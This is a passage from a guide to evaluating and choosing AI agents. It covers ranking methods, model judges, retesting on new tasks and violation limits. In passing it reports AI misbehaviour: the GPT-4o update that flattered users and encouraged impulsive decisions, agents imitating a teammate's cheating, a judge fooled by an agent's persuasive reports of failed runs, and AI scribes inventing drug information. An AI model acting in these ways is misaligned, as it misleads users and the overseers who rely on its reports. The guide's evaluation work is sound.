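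The third condition is risky because an agent that overestimates its position will rate it as highly as a better agent would. If a robot drives into a dead end and still predicts a quick delivery, the method may report that the robot prefers dead ends. An evaluator can check for this by running both agents to the end of the episode from a sample of the splits and comparing their actual returns.

Confidence is also a less solid quantity than it sounds. Gajcin and colleagues calculate it with the softmax function, which turns Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

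share of action a = e^Q(s, a) / Σ e^Q(s, b)

When two actions have Q-values that differ by 1, the better one gets a confidence of 73%. If the designers multiply every reward by ten, the difference becomes 10 and the confidence rises above 99.99%, although the agent's choices stay the same. With rewards as large as 1,000, almost any preference could pass the test unless the program rescales the Q-values first. If it rescales them to between 0 and 1, the confidence with five actions can never exceed about 40%, so nothing would pass a threshold of 0.8. Users should therefore set the threshold after looking at the confidence values their own agents produce.

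### Ten people rank six agents

Picking the better of two agents is easier than ranking a whole list, but people need a ranking if their first choice may turn out to be too expensive. Dodge and colleagues asked ten people to rank the six noughts-and-crosses agents from their tournament, five of which the researchers had deliberately damaged. The participants were aged 20 to 68 and came from fields including art, finance and engineering. Each had two hours to watch whichever games they wanted.

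The participants could also open three charts of how an agent had scored its possible moves, one arranged by time, one by board position, and one from best to worst. After each game, they wrote down what had happened, what they found good or bad about it, and whether the chart had helped. They also rated both players from novice to expert.

Two people got the whole ranking right. On average, participants put 2.9 of the six agents in the correct place, and their errors added up to 3.8 places. Guessing would give one correct agent and errors of 11.7 places on average, so people learned a good deal from watching. The best and worst agents were the easiest to place. Seven people got each of them right, while only three got the third agent right and three the fourth.

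Those two agents were nearly evenly matched in the tournament. Someone who only counted wins would need almost 3,000 games between them to have an 80% chance of detecting the third agent's small advantage. A computer can play that many overnight, but no one can watch them all. Watching is therefore better for learning how two close agents win and lose than for deciding which one wins more often.

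How people spent their two hours made a noticeable difference:

| Approach | People | Agents in the correct place | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many games, about three minutes each | 4 | 4.25 | 2 places |
| Fewer games, studied closely | 5 | 2 | 5.6 places |

The remaining participant watched few games and did not spend long on them. Both people with perfect rankings were in the first group. One of them watched 34 games, and the weaker player won about a quarter of those. This person saw the best agent lose to the worst once but beat it four times. Another participant, who studied games more closely, saw the best agent play only once, in a game it lost, and ranked it third.

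Nine people are too few to prove that watching more games is better, and people who worked quickly may also have been better at the task. Still, the result fits what happened with the indecisive frog. One unrepresentative game or clip can outweigh a lot of good play if the viewer sees little else.

It is harder to judge how much the charts helped, because the study had no group without them. The people who studied games closely wrote more thoughtful comments about the charts but ranked the agents less accurately. No chart suited everyone. One of the two successful participants kept the same chart open for more than an hour, partly because it resembled the win-probability graphs in televised sport. The other ranked the third agent above the fourth because its decision-making in the graphs "made a lot of sense to me". That ranking was correct, but an agent whose decisions look sensible doesn't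 necessarily win more games.

One participant independently devised a method similar to part of DISAGREEMENTS. They opened a game for each agent with the same opponent and turn order, advanced every game two moves at a time, and compared the charts, switching between agents 357 times. This exposed their mistaken assumption that a steep curve in one chart was the sign of a good player. But it left little time for finished games, and they placed only two agents correctly.

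When averaged, the ratings people gave after each game followed the true order more closely than their final rankings did. An evaluator could ask viewers to rate each episode as they go and calculate the ranking from those ratings, so that the result doesn't depend on what viewers remember at the end.

### Keeping the score out of sight

Neither Amitai and Amir nor Dodge and colleagues showed viewers the agents' scores. Dodge and colleagues left out overall statistics because they were using them as the correct answer. Someone who works from a model list will normally have seen the scores before watching any footage, and people can interpret the same footage in more than one way. A frog that jumps back and forth between logs may look confused to a viewer who knows it has a low score, but patient if the score is high.

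The two studies can't show how strong this effect is. To measure it, researchers could show the same clips to three groups, giving one group the true scores, one swapped scores and one no scores. Unless an evaluator knows that the effect is small, it is sensible to hide the agents' names and scores until viewers have written down what they saw. This takes almost no extra work and keeps viewers from simply confirming the listed scores.

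### Agents that never meet in the same situation

After a few steps, language-model agents have usually read different files, written different notes and received different results, so they rarely reach identical situations where their choices can be compared. They also don't normally have Q-values, which the importance formulas require.

The simplest substitute is to match runs by task. SeaView's comparison screen does this by listing the tasks that only one of two agents solved. When the agents' scores are tied, some tasks that both solved are also worth opening, since the agents may have solved them in different ways. One run of each agent isn't enough. If two agents each test their work before submitting it in half their runs, a single pair of transcripts will show a difference half the time, even though both agents test equally often.

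An evaluator can get closer to a real disagreement state by saving one. The harness copies the files, database and transcript at some point in agent A's run, and both agents continue from the copy. As with DISAGREEMENTS, the evaluator should also repeat this from a point in B's run. If B succeeds as often as A from A's halfway point but less often from its own, B's weakness is probably in how it starts the task.

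Each agent needs several attempts from the same starting point. If agent A finishes the task in eight attempts out of ten and agent B in four, the 40-percentage-point difference has a standard error of 20 points, so it is barely distinguishable from chance.

The method has limits that a game simulator doesn't. Nobody can restore a live website, or a customer who has already replied, to an earlier state. The transcript may mention tools that the second agent's harness doesn't have. The second agent also inherits a history it would not have produced, and Vaid's experiments with agents that had seen a teammate cheat showed that this can affect behaviour. Giving it only the saved files and a short neutral summary avoids some of this, but then the two agents start from slightly different points.

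In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) ran a similar experiment but exchanged plans between agents instead of saved states. The agents had two hours to write a program that predicts the condition of industrial equipment, such as how much life an engine has left. The programs were then tested on machines or operating conditions the agents had not seen. A plain-text plan of a few hundred words accounted for most of the performance gap between two leading agents. When the stronger agent received the weaker one's plan, its performance fell to the weaker one's level, and the two agents' predictions were often identical.

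This is better evidence than a difference spotted in two transcripts, because the researchers changed one thing and measured the result. It suggests that the stronger agent did better because of the design it chose, not how well it wrote the code. Someone comparing these two agents could learn more from their plans than from hours of tool calls. In work such as customer service, the agent responds to whatever the customer says next, so there may be no plan to swap.

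### Lining up whole runs

When two runs have no situation in common, software can still measure how similar they are overall. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, used a technique called dynamic time warping to compare simulated robot hands with human demonstrations. It matches the steps of two sequences in order, and lets one step match several in the other sequence, so that the total distance is as small as possible. If d(i, j) is the distance between step i of one run and step j of the other, the smallest total up to those steps is

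D(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)]

Suppose robot A's run is corridor, corridor, lift, office, and robot B's is corridor, lift, lift, lift, office. Let d be 0 for the same place and 1 for different places. Both of A's corridor steps can match B's one, and A's lift step can match all three of B's, so the total distance is 0. The robots took the same route at different speeds. If the concern is a late parcel, this distance would hide the difference in timing, so an evaluator should compare the times separately.

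Guo and colleagues also used the Wasserstein distance, which ignores order and measures how far one collection of situations or actions would have to shift to match another. Using both measures can distinguish agents that do different things from agents that do similar things in a different order. The comparison used only 25 human demonstrations per task, and the researchers kept just a tenth of them for testing. People who were shown recordings easily told the ordinary trained agents from humans.

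For language-model agents, each step could be a tool call, with a distance of 0 for the same tool used on the same file and larger distances for less similar calls. The distance between two agents' runs means little without a baseline, such as the distance between runs of the same agent. If A's runs are on average 12 units from B's but also 11 units from each other, the evaluator has mostly measured how much A varies. A large distance shows only that two agents differ, so the evaluator still has to find out how they differ and whether it matters.

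### Having a model read the transcripts

A language model can read far more transcripts than a person. Kapoor and colleagues used one to search logs for kinds of misconduct they had already defined, but a model can also look for differences that nobody has specified in advance. An evaluator gives the model several pairs of runs on the same tasks, without the agents' names, and asks what one agent does that the other doesn't. The evaluator should show it each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever transcript comes first.

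A fluent description of a difference may be wrong, or true only of the runs the model was given. The evaluator can check it fairly easily by testing whether it helps another reader tell the agents apart. Suppose the description is that agent A rereads the instructions before submitting its work and agent B doesn't. The evaluator gives the reader this description and 20 new, unlabelled pairs of runs, and the reader picks the run in each pair that they think is A's. Someone who guesses will get 16 or more right less than 1% of the time, so a score of 16 would be good evidence that the difference is real. If the description doesn't help the reader, it isn't a useful reason to prefer one of the agents.

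Evaluators also use models as judges to decide which of two runs was better or whether a run succeeded. The usual test of a judge is whether it agrees with people. Patel and colleagues measured agreement on a sample of 30 scenarios from *PHMForge* (2026), a set of 99 tasks in which agents assess the condition of engines, rotating machinery and batteries. Human experts' agreement with one another was between 0.74 and 0.82, while agreement involving the automated judge was 0.61.

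These figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the verdicts were pass or fail and about half were passes, two raters would disagree by chance about 50% of the time. An alpha of 0.61 would then correspond to disagreement on about 20% of the scenarios, or six out of 30. The range for human raters would correspond to three or four. With so few scenarios, a difference of two or three verdicts could easily be due to chance. Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the judge is a weaker rater than the experts is plausible, but this sample is weak evidence for it. The sample also leaves out the battery tasks, which had only one human rater.

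The benchmark itself scores agents with fixed rules, so the judge's mistakes don't affect its results. They would matter on a list that depends on a judge. Suppose a judge gets 20% of verdicts wrong, whatever the agent. An agent with a true success rate of p would get a measured rate of

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

If the judge's error rates are the same for every agent, a true lead of 10 points might shrink to 6, which makes it harder to tell from luck but leaves the order unchanged. Error rates that differ between agents are more dangerous because they can reverse the order. Suppose agent A really succeeds 60% of the time and B 66%, but A writes more persuasive reports. If the judge never fails a good run but passes 30% of A's failures and 10% of B's, A will score 72% and B about 69%. The judge's rate of agreement with people can't reveal this if it is pooled across all the agents.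 An evaluator should have people check some of the judge's verdicts for each agent, including both passes and failures.

Patel and colleagues also worry that changing the judge, or its instructions, can change a ranking even when the agents stay the same. They argue that every leaderboard needs some component that doesn't rely on a judge, because otherwise nobody can detect such a shift. Their best example is the checker in the Gaia2 benchmark. People write down in advance which actions a task requires and which must come before others, and software compares each run with this record, including its timing. On 450 hand-labelled runs, the checker had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. If "positive" means a successful run, 99% of the runs it accepted were successful, and it accepted 95% of the successful runs.

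Another example from Patel and colleagues compares a language model's classifications of equipment with those of a rule-based program. Agreement rose from 0.68 to 0.91 when developers gave the model more tightly constrained instructions. They attribute the improvement to the instructions, not to a better model. This kind of comparison doesn't require a judge, but it measures whether the model follows the rules, so a model that correctly spotted a fault the rules had missed would score lower for it.

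Two agents can both pass fixed checks like these and still differ in ways the checks weren't written to detect. To find those, an evaluator can have a model read every pair of runs and suggest differences, then have people read the pairs where a suggested difference would change the choice of agent.

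## Testing the leading agents again and choosing

By this stage an evaluator usually has a shortlist of two or three agents. Retesting them on new tasks removes the bias from picking the top entry, and can also show whether the agents rank the same when the tasks change.

### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is how well a ranking on test tasks forecasts the ranking on new tasks. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues argue that leaderboards should be built around it instead of the average score. They measure it with Spearman's rank correlation. If n agents have no ties, and d is the number of places an agent moves between the two rankings,

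ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the order stays the same, −1 if it reverses, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. With five agents, swapping the top two gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Swapping the bottom two also gives 0.9, although only the first swap matters to someone who plans to use the top agent. In a list of 20, the leader could drop to last place while the others kept their order, and the correlation would still be 0.71. So a buyer should also check whether the top few agents stay near the top.

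### A competition with hidden tasks

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 competition for agents that help maintain industrial equipment, which Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) describe in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*. Of the 149 teams that registered, only 24 scored above zero. Teams could change how the agent drew up its plan on the planning track, and how it carried out a fixed plan on the execution track. Every agent used the same language model.

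Teams could submit up to 50 times. They received scores and some diagnostic feedback on 11 tasks, but never saw the tasks. The organisers then ran each team's best submission on 11 hidden tasks.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Correlation between public and hidden rankings | 0.69 | −0.13 |
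| 95% interval for the correlation | 0.35 to 0.87 | −0.64 to 0.45 |

In planning, the public ranking moderately predicted the hidden one. (An appendix gives 0.62 instead of 0.69, possibly because it covers only the 11 teams that entered both tracks.) Patel, Shyalika and colleagues conclude that public execution scores gave no information about hidden performance, but the interval is too wide to settle this. Patel and colleagues, some of whom worked on both papers, more cautiously call the execution result suggestive.

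Eleven tasks is also a small sample, so a 55% success rate has a standard error of about 15 points. If the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, two tests with that much error would correlate at only 10² / (10² + 15²) = 0.31, even if both measured the same skill. The expected correlation is somewhat higher when all the teams get the same tasks, but a correlation near zero would still be unsurprising. The public leader in execution fell from eight tasks solved to five, while two other teams rose from five to seven.

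The hidden tasks listed in the paper's appendix are mostly variations on the public ones, although the main text describes them as coming from "unseen asset classes". For example, one public task was to find the metadata of Chiller 6, and its hidden counterpart was to find the metadata of Chiller 3. The competition therefore provides evidence about how agents handle small changes in wording and detail, but very little about how they handle different equipment.

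The final ranking gave public scores twice the weight of hidden ones. The overall winner solved five of the 11 hidden tasks on each track, and the scoring formula implies that the runner-up solved at least six on each. A difference of one task could easily be luck, but the hidden results gave a buyer no reason to prefer the winner.

### Three ways to choose new tasks

Patel and colleagues propose three tests of whether a ranking holds. They designed them for industrial agents, but the same idea works for a delivery robot:

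| Test | Industrial agent | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Other tasks from the same benchmark, in the same mix | Other parcels and offices in the same building |
| A different task family | Rank on five groups of tasks, such as those about chillers, and test on a sixth, such as hydraulic pumps | Another building |
| Reworded tasks | Paraphrases, renamed equipment, dates expressed differently, irrelevant details added | The same deliveries with offices renumbered and furniture moved |

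The first test is the easiest to pass. Patel and colleagues say that an evaluator learns little when an agent passes it, but that failing it counts heavily against the agent. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* supports the first claim. Across nine benchmarks, it estimates the reliability of rankings of complete agents at 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 means that the ranking doesn't depend on which tasks are drawn from the same source. So an agent that leads on one half of a large benchmark will usually do well on the other half.

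The same paper also compared models' average scores across the nine benchmarks with their scores on four other benchmarks. On average, about 73% of pairs of models were in the same order on both. A statistical model that separated each language model's general ability from the effects of particular benchmarks and harnesses raised this to about 89%. Each comparison included only six to 20 models, and the comparisons ranked language models, whereas a buyer ranks complete agents.

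Scores can change a lot from one task family to another. On PHMForge, the set of machinery tasks described earlier, success fell from 84.1% on bearings to 42.7% on motors, so a buyer who needs an agent for motors shouldn't expect 84.1%. But if every agent loses about the same amount, the ranking still holds, so an evaluator needs to compare rankings as well as scores.

For more distant task families, Patel and colleagues cite a finding from Exgentic, the software behind *The Open Agent Leaderboard*. Correlations between rankings on its six benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. At the lower end, a buyer could learn very little about an agent's performance on one kind of work from its lead in another.

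Rankings carry over better from one benchmark to another when the tasks are similar. *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work from images, produced model rankings that correlated only moderately with those of three general benchmarks (0.44 to 0.67). But its spatial planning tasks had a correlation of 0.895 with an interactive benchmark on physical tasks, across 12 models.

Even if the ranking on one metric carries over to a new setting, an evaluator can't assume that the rankings on the card's other metrics will. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave ten models open-ended instructions, first in an environment without any context and then in four public service scenarios. The correlation between the models' rankings in the two settings was 0.79 for how often they produced something, but only 0.19 for how often they read the available records. One model's reading rate changed by 55 percentage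 points.

The most useful new tasks are therefore the buyer's own. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), a guide for software developers, recommends using public benchmarks to eliminate weak models and the team's own tasks to choose among the rest. It suggests starting with five to ten common tasks, avoiding any so easy that every model succeeds or so hard that every model fails. Ten tasks can be enough to show that an agent can't use the company's software, but they are too few to separate two good agents, because the standard error is around 15 points.

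### A score with penalties for instability

Predictive validity can't rank agents by itself, because it is one number for the whole list. Patel and colleagues therefore propose a separate score for each agent:

score = α × M − β × S − γ × R

M is the agent's average on the original tasks, and S is the standard deviation of its rank across the new tests. R is the interquartile range of its results on individual tasks, which is the gap between the results a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The researchers plan to fit them by experiment but haven't done so, and they may still change the formula.

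Simple examples suggest that it needs to change. Suppose agent P averages 0.76 and ranks first, first and third on the three new tests. Agent Q averages 0.70 and ranks fourth every time. P does better on every test, but its ranks have a standard deviation of 0.94 and Q's have none. If R is 0.2 for both and the weights are equal, the scores are

P: (0.76 − 0.94 − 0.2) / 3 = −0.13

Q: (0.70 − 0 − 0.2) / 3 = 0.17

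P comes out ahead only if α is at least about 16 times β, partly because averages run from 0 to 1 while ranks are counted in places. The formula also penalises an agent for sometimes doing better than its usual rank.

Pass-or-fail tasks cause a different problem. An agent that solves 74% of them has an R of 1, because when its results are sorted from worst to best, the one a quarter of the way up is a failure and the one three quarters of the way up is a success. An agent that solves 76% has an R of 0, and so does one that solves 24%. If the agents' ranks never change and the weights are equal, the 24% agent scores 0.08 and the 74% agent scores −0.09.

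Fitting the weights might reduce these errors, but it is simpler to skip the formula and compare the agents' success rates on the new tests directly. The evaluator will already have these rates, because the tests have to be run before S can be calculated. The evaluator can list the rates in their own columns and give most attention to the tests closest to the intended work.

Patel and colleagues say they would withdraw their argument unless the correlation is below 0.85 on at least two of the three tests and agents from the original top three drop out of the top five in at least 10% of the held-out splits. The second condition is closer to what a buyer needs to know. They also require the overlap between the new score's top ten and the top ten by average to be below 0.85. This is very easy to meet, because replacing one agent out of ten already reduces the overlap to 9/11, or 0.82.

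They haven't run the full experiment, and all their evidence comes from industrial maintenance. None of it compares rankings with results in actual use, such as how often operators overrule an agent.

### Limits before ranking

A buyer should apply any limits on serious failures first and rank only the agents that meet them.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a purchase that had no such limits at the scoring stage. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 suppliers of AI scribes, programs that turn a recorded medical consultation into notes. Scribes do less than most agents, but Supply Ontario chose them from a table of points much like a list of model metrics. Suppliers first declared that they met the basic requirements, and evaluators then scored them out of 530. A presence in Ontario was worth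 159 points and the accuracy of the notes 20. The pass mark was 371, with no minimum in any category, so a supplier with zero for accuracy, security and bias controls could still have scored 437.

Evaluators checked the notes from two simulated consultations. Twelve of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine invented information. Suppliers produced the notes on their own premises, where they could have run their systems on a recording several times and submitted the best result.

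Physicians objected to the audit because doctors are expected to review the notes, and one pointed out that the tests dated from 2024, according to the medical journal JMIR. The Auditor General of Ontario did mention guidelines on reviewing notes, but found that doctors didn't have to confirm they had reviewed them. Supply Ontario rejected a recommendation to give accuracy and security more weight, but agreed to set minimum scores in future. If the minimums cover accuracy, they matter more than a higher weight would have, because a supplier could still have made up for bad notes with points for local presence.

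### Choosing between three agents

A limit on violations also needs a rule for agents that haven't committed any yet. If an agent's true violation rate is π, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives the 95% upper bound:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact version for small medical trials. The approximation is called the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that didn't occur in any trial.

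Suppose a company wants an agent to issue refunds. It allows serious violations, such as paying the wrong customer, in at most 2% of runs, and passes an agent only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious violations is within that limit.

| Agent | Success rate | Runs with a serious violation | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 74% | 6 in 300 | 3.9% | Fails |
| Y | 71% | 0 in 300 | 1.0% | Passes |
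| Z | 70% | 0 in 40 | 7.5% | Not tested enough |

X's measured rate is exactly 2%, so its true rate could easily be higher. Under this rule, an agent with 300 runs can have at most one violation. Z may be as safe as Y, but 40 runs are too few to show that. Z needs 150 clean runs in total to pass, 110 more than it has now.

Requiring a perfect record can rule out acceptable agents. An agent with a true violation rate of 1%, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of completing 150 clean runs. Stopping as soon as an agent reaches 150 also treats the candidates unequally, so the company should decide on the number of runs in advance and give Z the same 300 as the others.

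The company should choose Y for now. Choosing Y over X may not lower the success rate, because X's 3-point lead has a standard error of 3.6 points if the agents' results are independent. If X had also met the limit, the company could choose by success rate alone only if X's lead were too large to be luck and there were no other reason to prefer either agent.

The bound depends on how the company tested Y. If the 300 runs were 60 tasks repeated five times, and violations depend mostly on the task, the evidence is closer to 60 independent runs and the bound is about 5%. Y would then fail the limit despite having no recorded violations. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the company's checks detect only half of all serious violations,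 Y's upper bound doubles from 1% to 2%, which leaves no margin.

### What to record

Whoever makes the choice should write down the limits and weights before seeing any results, and the reasons for the choice promptly after making it. After the industrial competition, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues recalculated the ranking under 80 variations of the scoring formula, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them. When the ranking depends this much on the formula, someone could choose a favourite and then find a formula to justify it.

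For the refund agent, a useful record would fit on one page:

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Agent | Versions of the model and harness, settings, tools and permissions |
| Rules | The 2% limit, how the company defines a serious violation, and the date it set both |
| Evidence | Tasks, runs, successes and violations for X, Y and Z, with links to the transcripts |
| Reason | Y passed the limit; X failed; Z had too few runs |
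| Doubts | Untested kinds of refund, and anything reviewers disliked but couldn't measure |
| Reopening the choice | Trial results that would reject Y, and changes that require a new test |

The results for the rejected agents are worth keeping because X might pass after an update. The version numbers matter because a supplier may change the model without changing its name. Microsoft recommends setting up the test so that a team can repeat it whenever the model, the harness or the connected software changes.

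### A limited trial in use

Even a careful test can miss something that becomes obvious in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the language model then used in ChatGPT, that the company released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The update had done well on most of the company's tests, and a small group of users had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily.

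OpenAI decided that the good results outweighed the testers' doubts and completed the launch on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The small user trial didn't prevent this, partly because it measured whether people liked the model. People often like being agreed with, and OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. A trial needs at least one measure that wasn't used to train or choose the agent. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good, and that it may let volunteers test some models before release.

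The refund company could give Y its first 500 real requests and have an employee check each decision before any money moves. It could decide in advance to end the trial at the second serious violation. If Y's true rate of serious violations is 1%, which the earlier test couldn't rule out, this rule has a 96% chance of ending the trial. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is about 9%. The employee should also note anything that seems wrong but isn't a listed violation, since the list may be incomplete.

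The trial also checks the success rate. On 500 requests, a rate near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so if Y succeeds on only 60%, the test tasks were probably easier than the real ones or of a different kind. The company could then run Y and Z on copies of the trial requests in a test system, where neither can issue a real refund. It could also include X if X has changed enough to justify a new safety test.

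### What the checks cost

At the prices of the top five entries on *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, 300 runs of one agent would cost about $200 to $2,600. Checking the runs may cost more. If an employee needs five minutes to check each run, 300 runs would take 25 hours to check, and the trial of 500 requests would take about 42 hours.

Ranking many models across many kinds of work is much more expensive. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* puts the cost of its full set of nine benchmarks at more than $47,000. It estimates that spreading the runs more evenly would give similar reliability for about $19,000. By its estimate, a slightly less reliable ranking would need 14 tasks per benchmark and cost $8,144. Patel and colleagues worry that the extra testing they propose could concentrate evaluation in wealthy institutions, and suggest that researchers share sets of reworded tasks.

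Evaluators can cut more tasks when measuring success than when checking for rare violations. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) selected small sets of tasks by difficulty and used them to estimate agents' pass rates on a full test. For one family of agents, the average error was 4.0 percentage points with 50 tasks, less than a tenth of the total, and 1.7 points with 200. But 50 runs without a serious violation leave an upper bound of 6% on the violation rate, however well those tasks predict the pass rate.

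The refund company still has to decide whether to finish testing Z. The other 260 runs would cost about $170 to $2,200, and checking them would take nearly 22 hours. That could be worthwhile if Z is much cheaper to run than Y, or if the company wants a replacement ready in case Y fails its trial.
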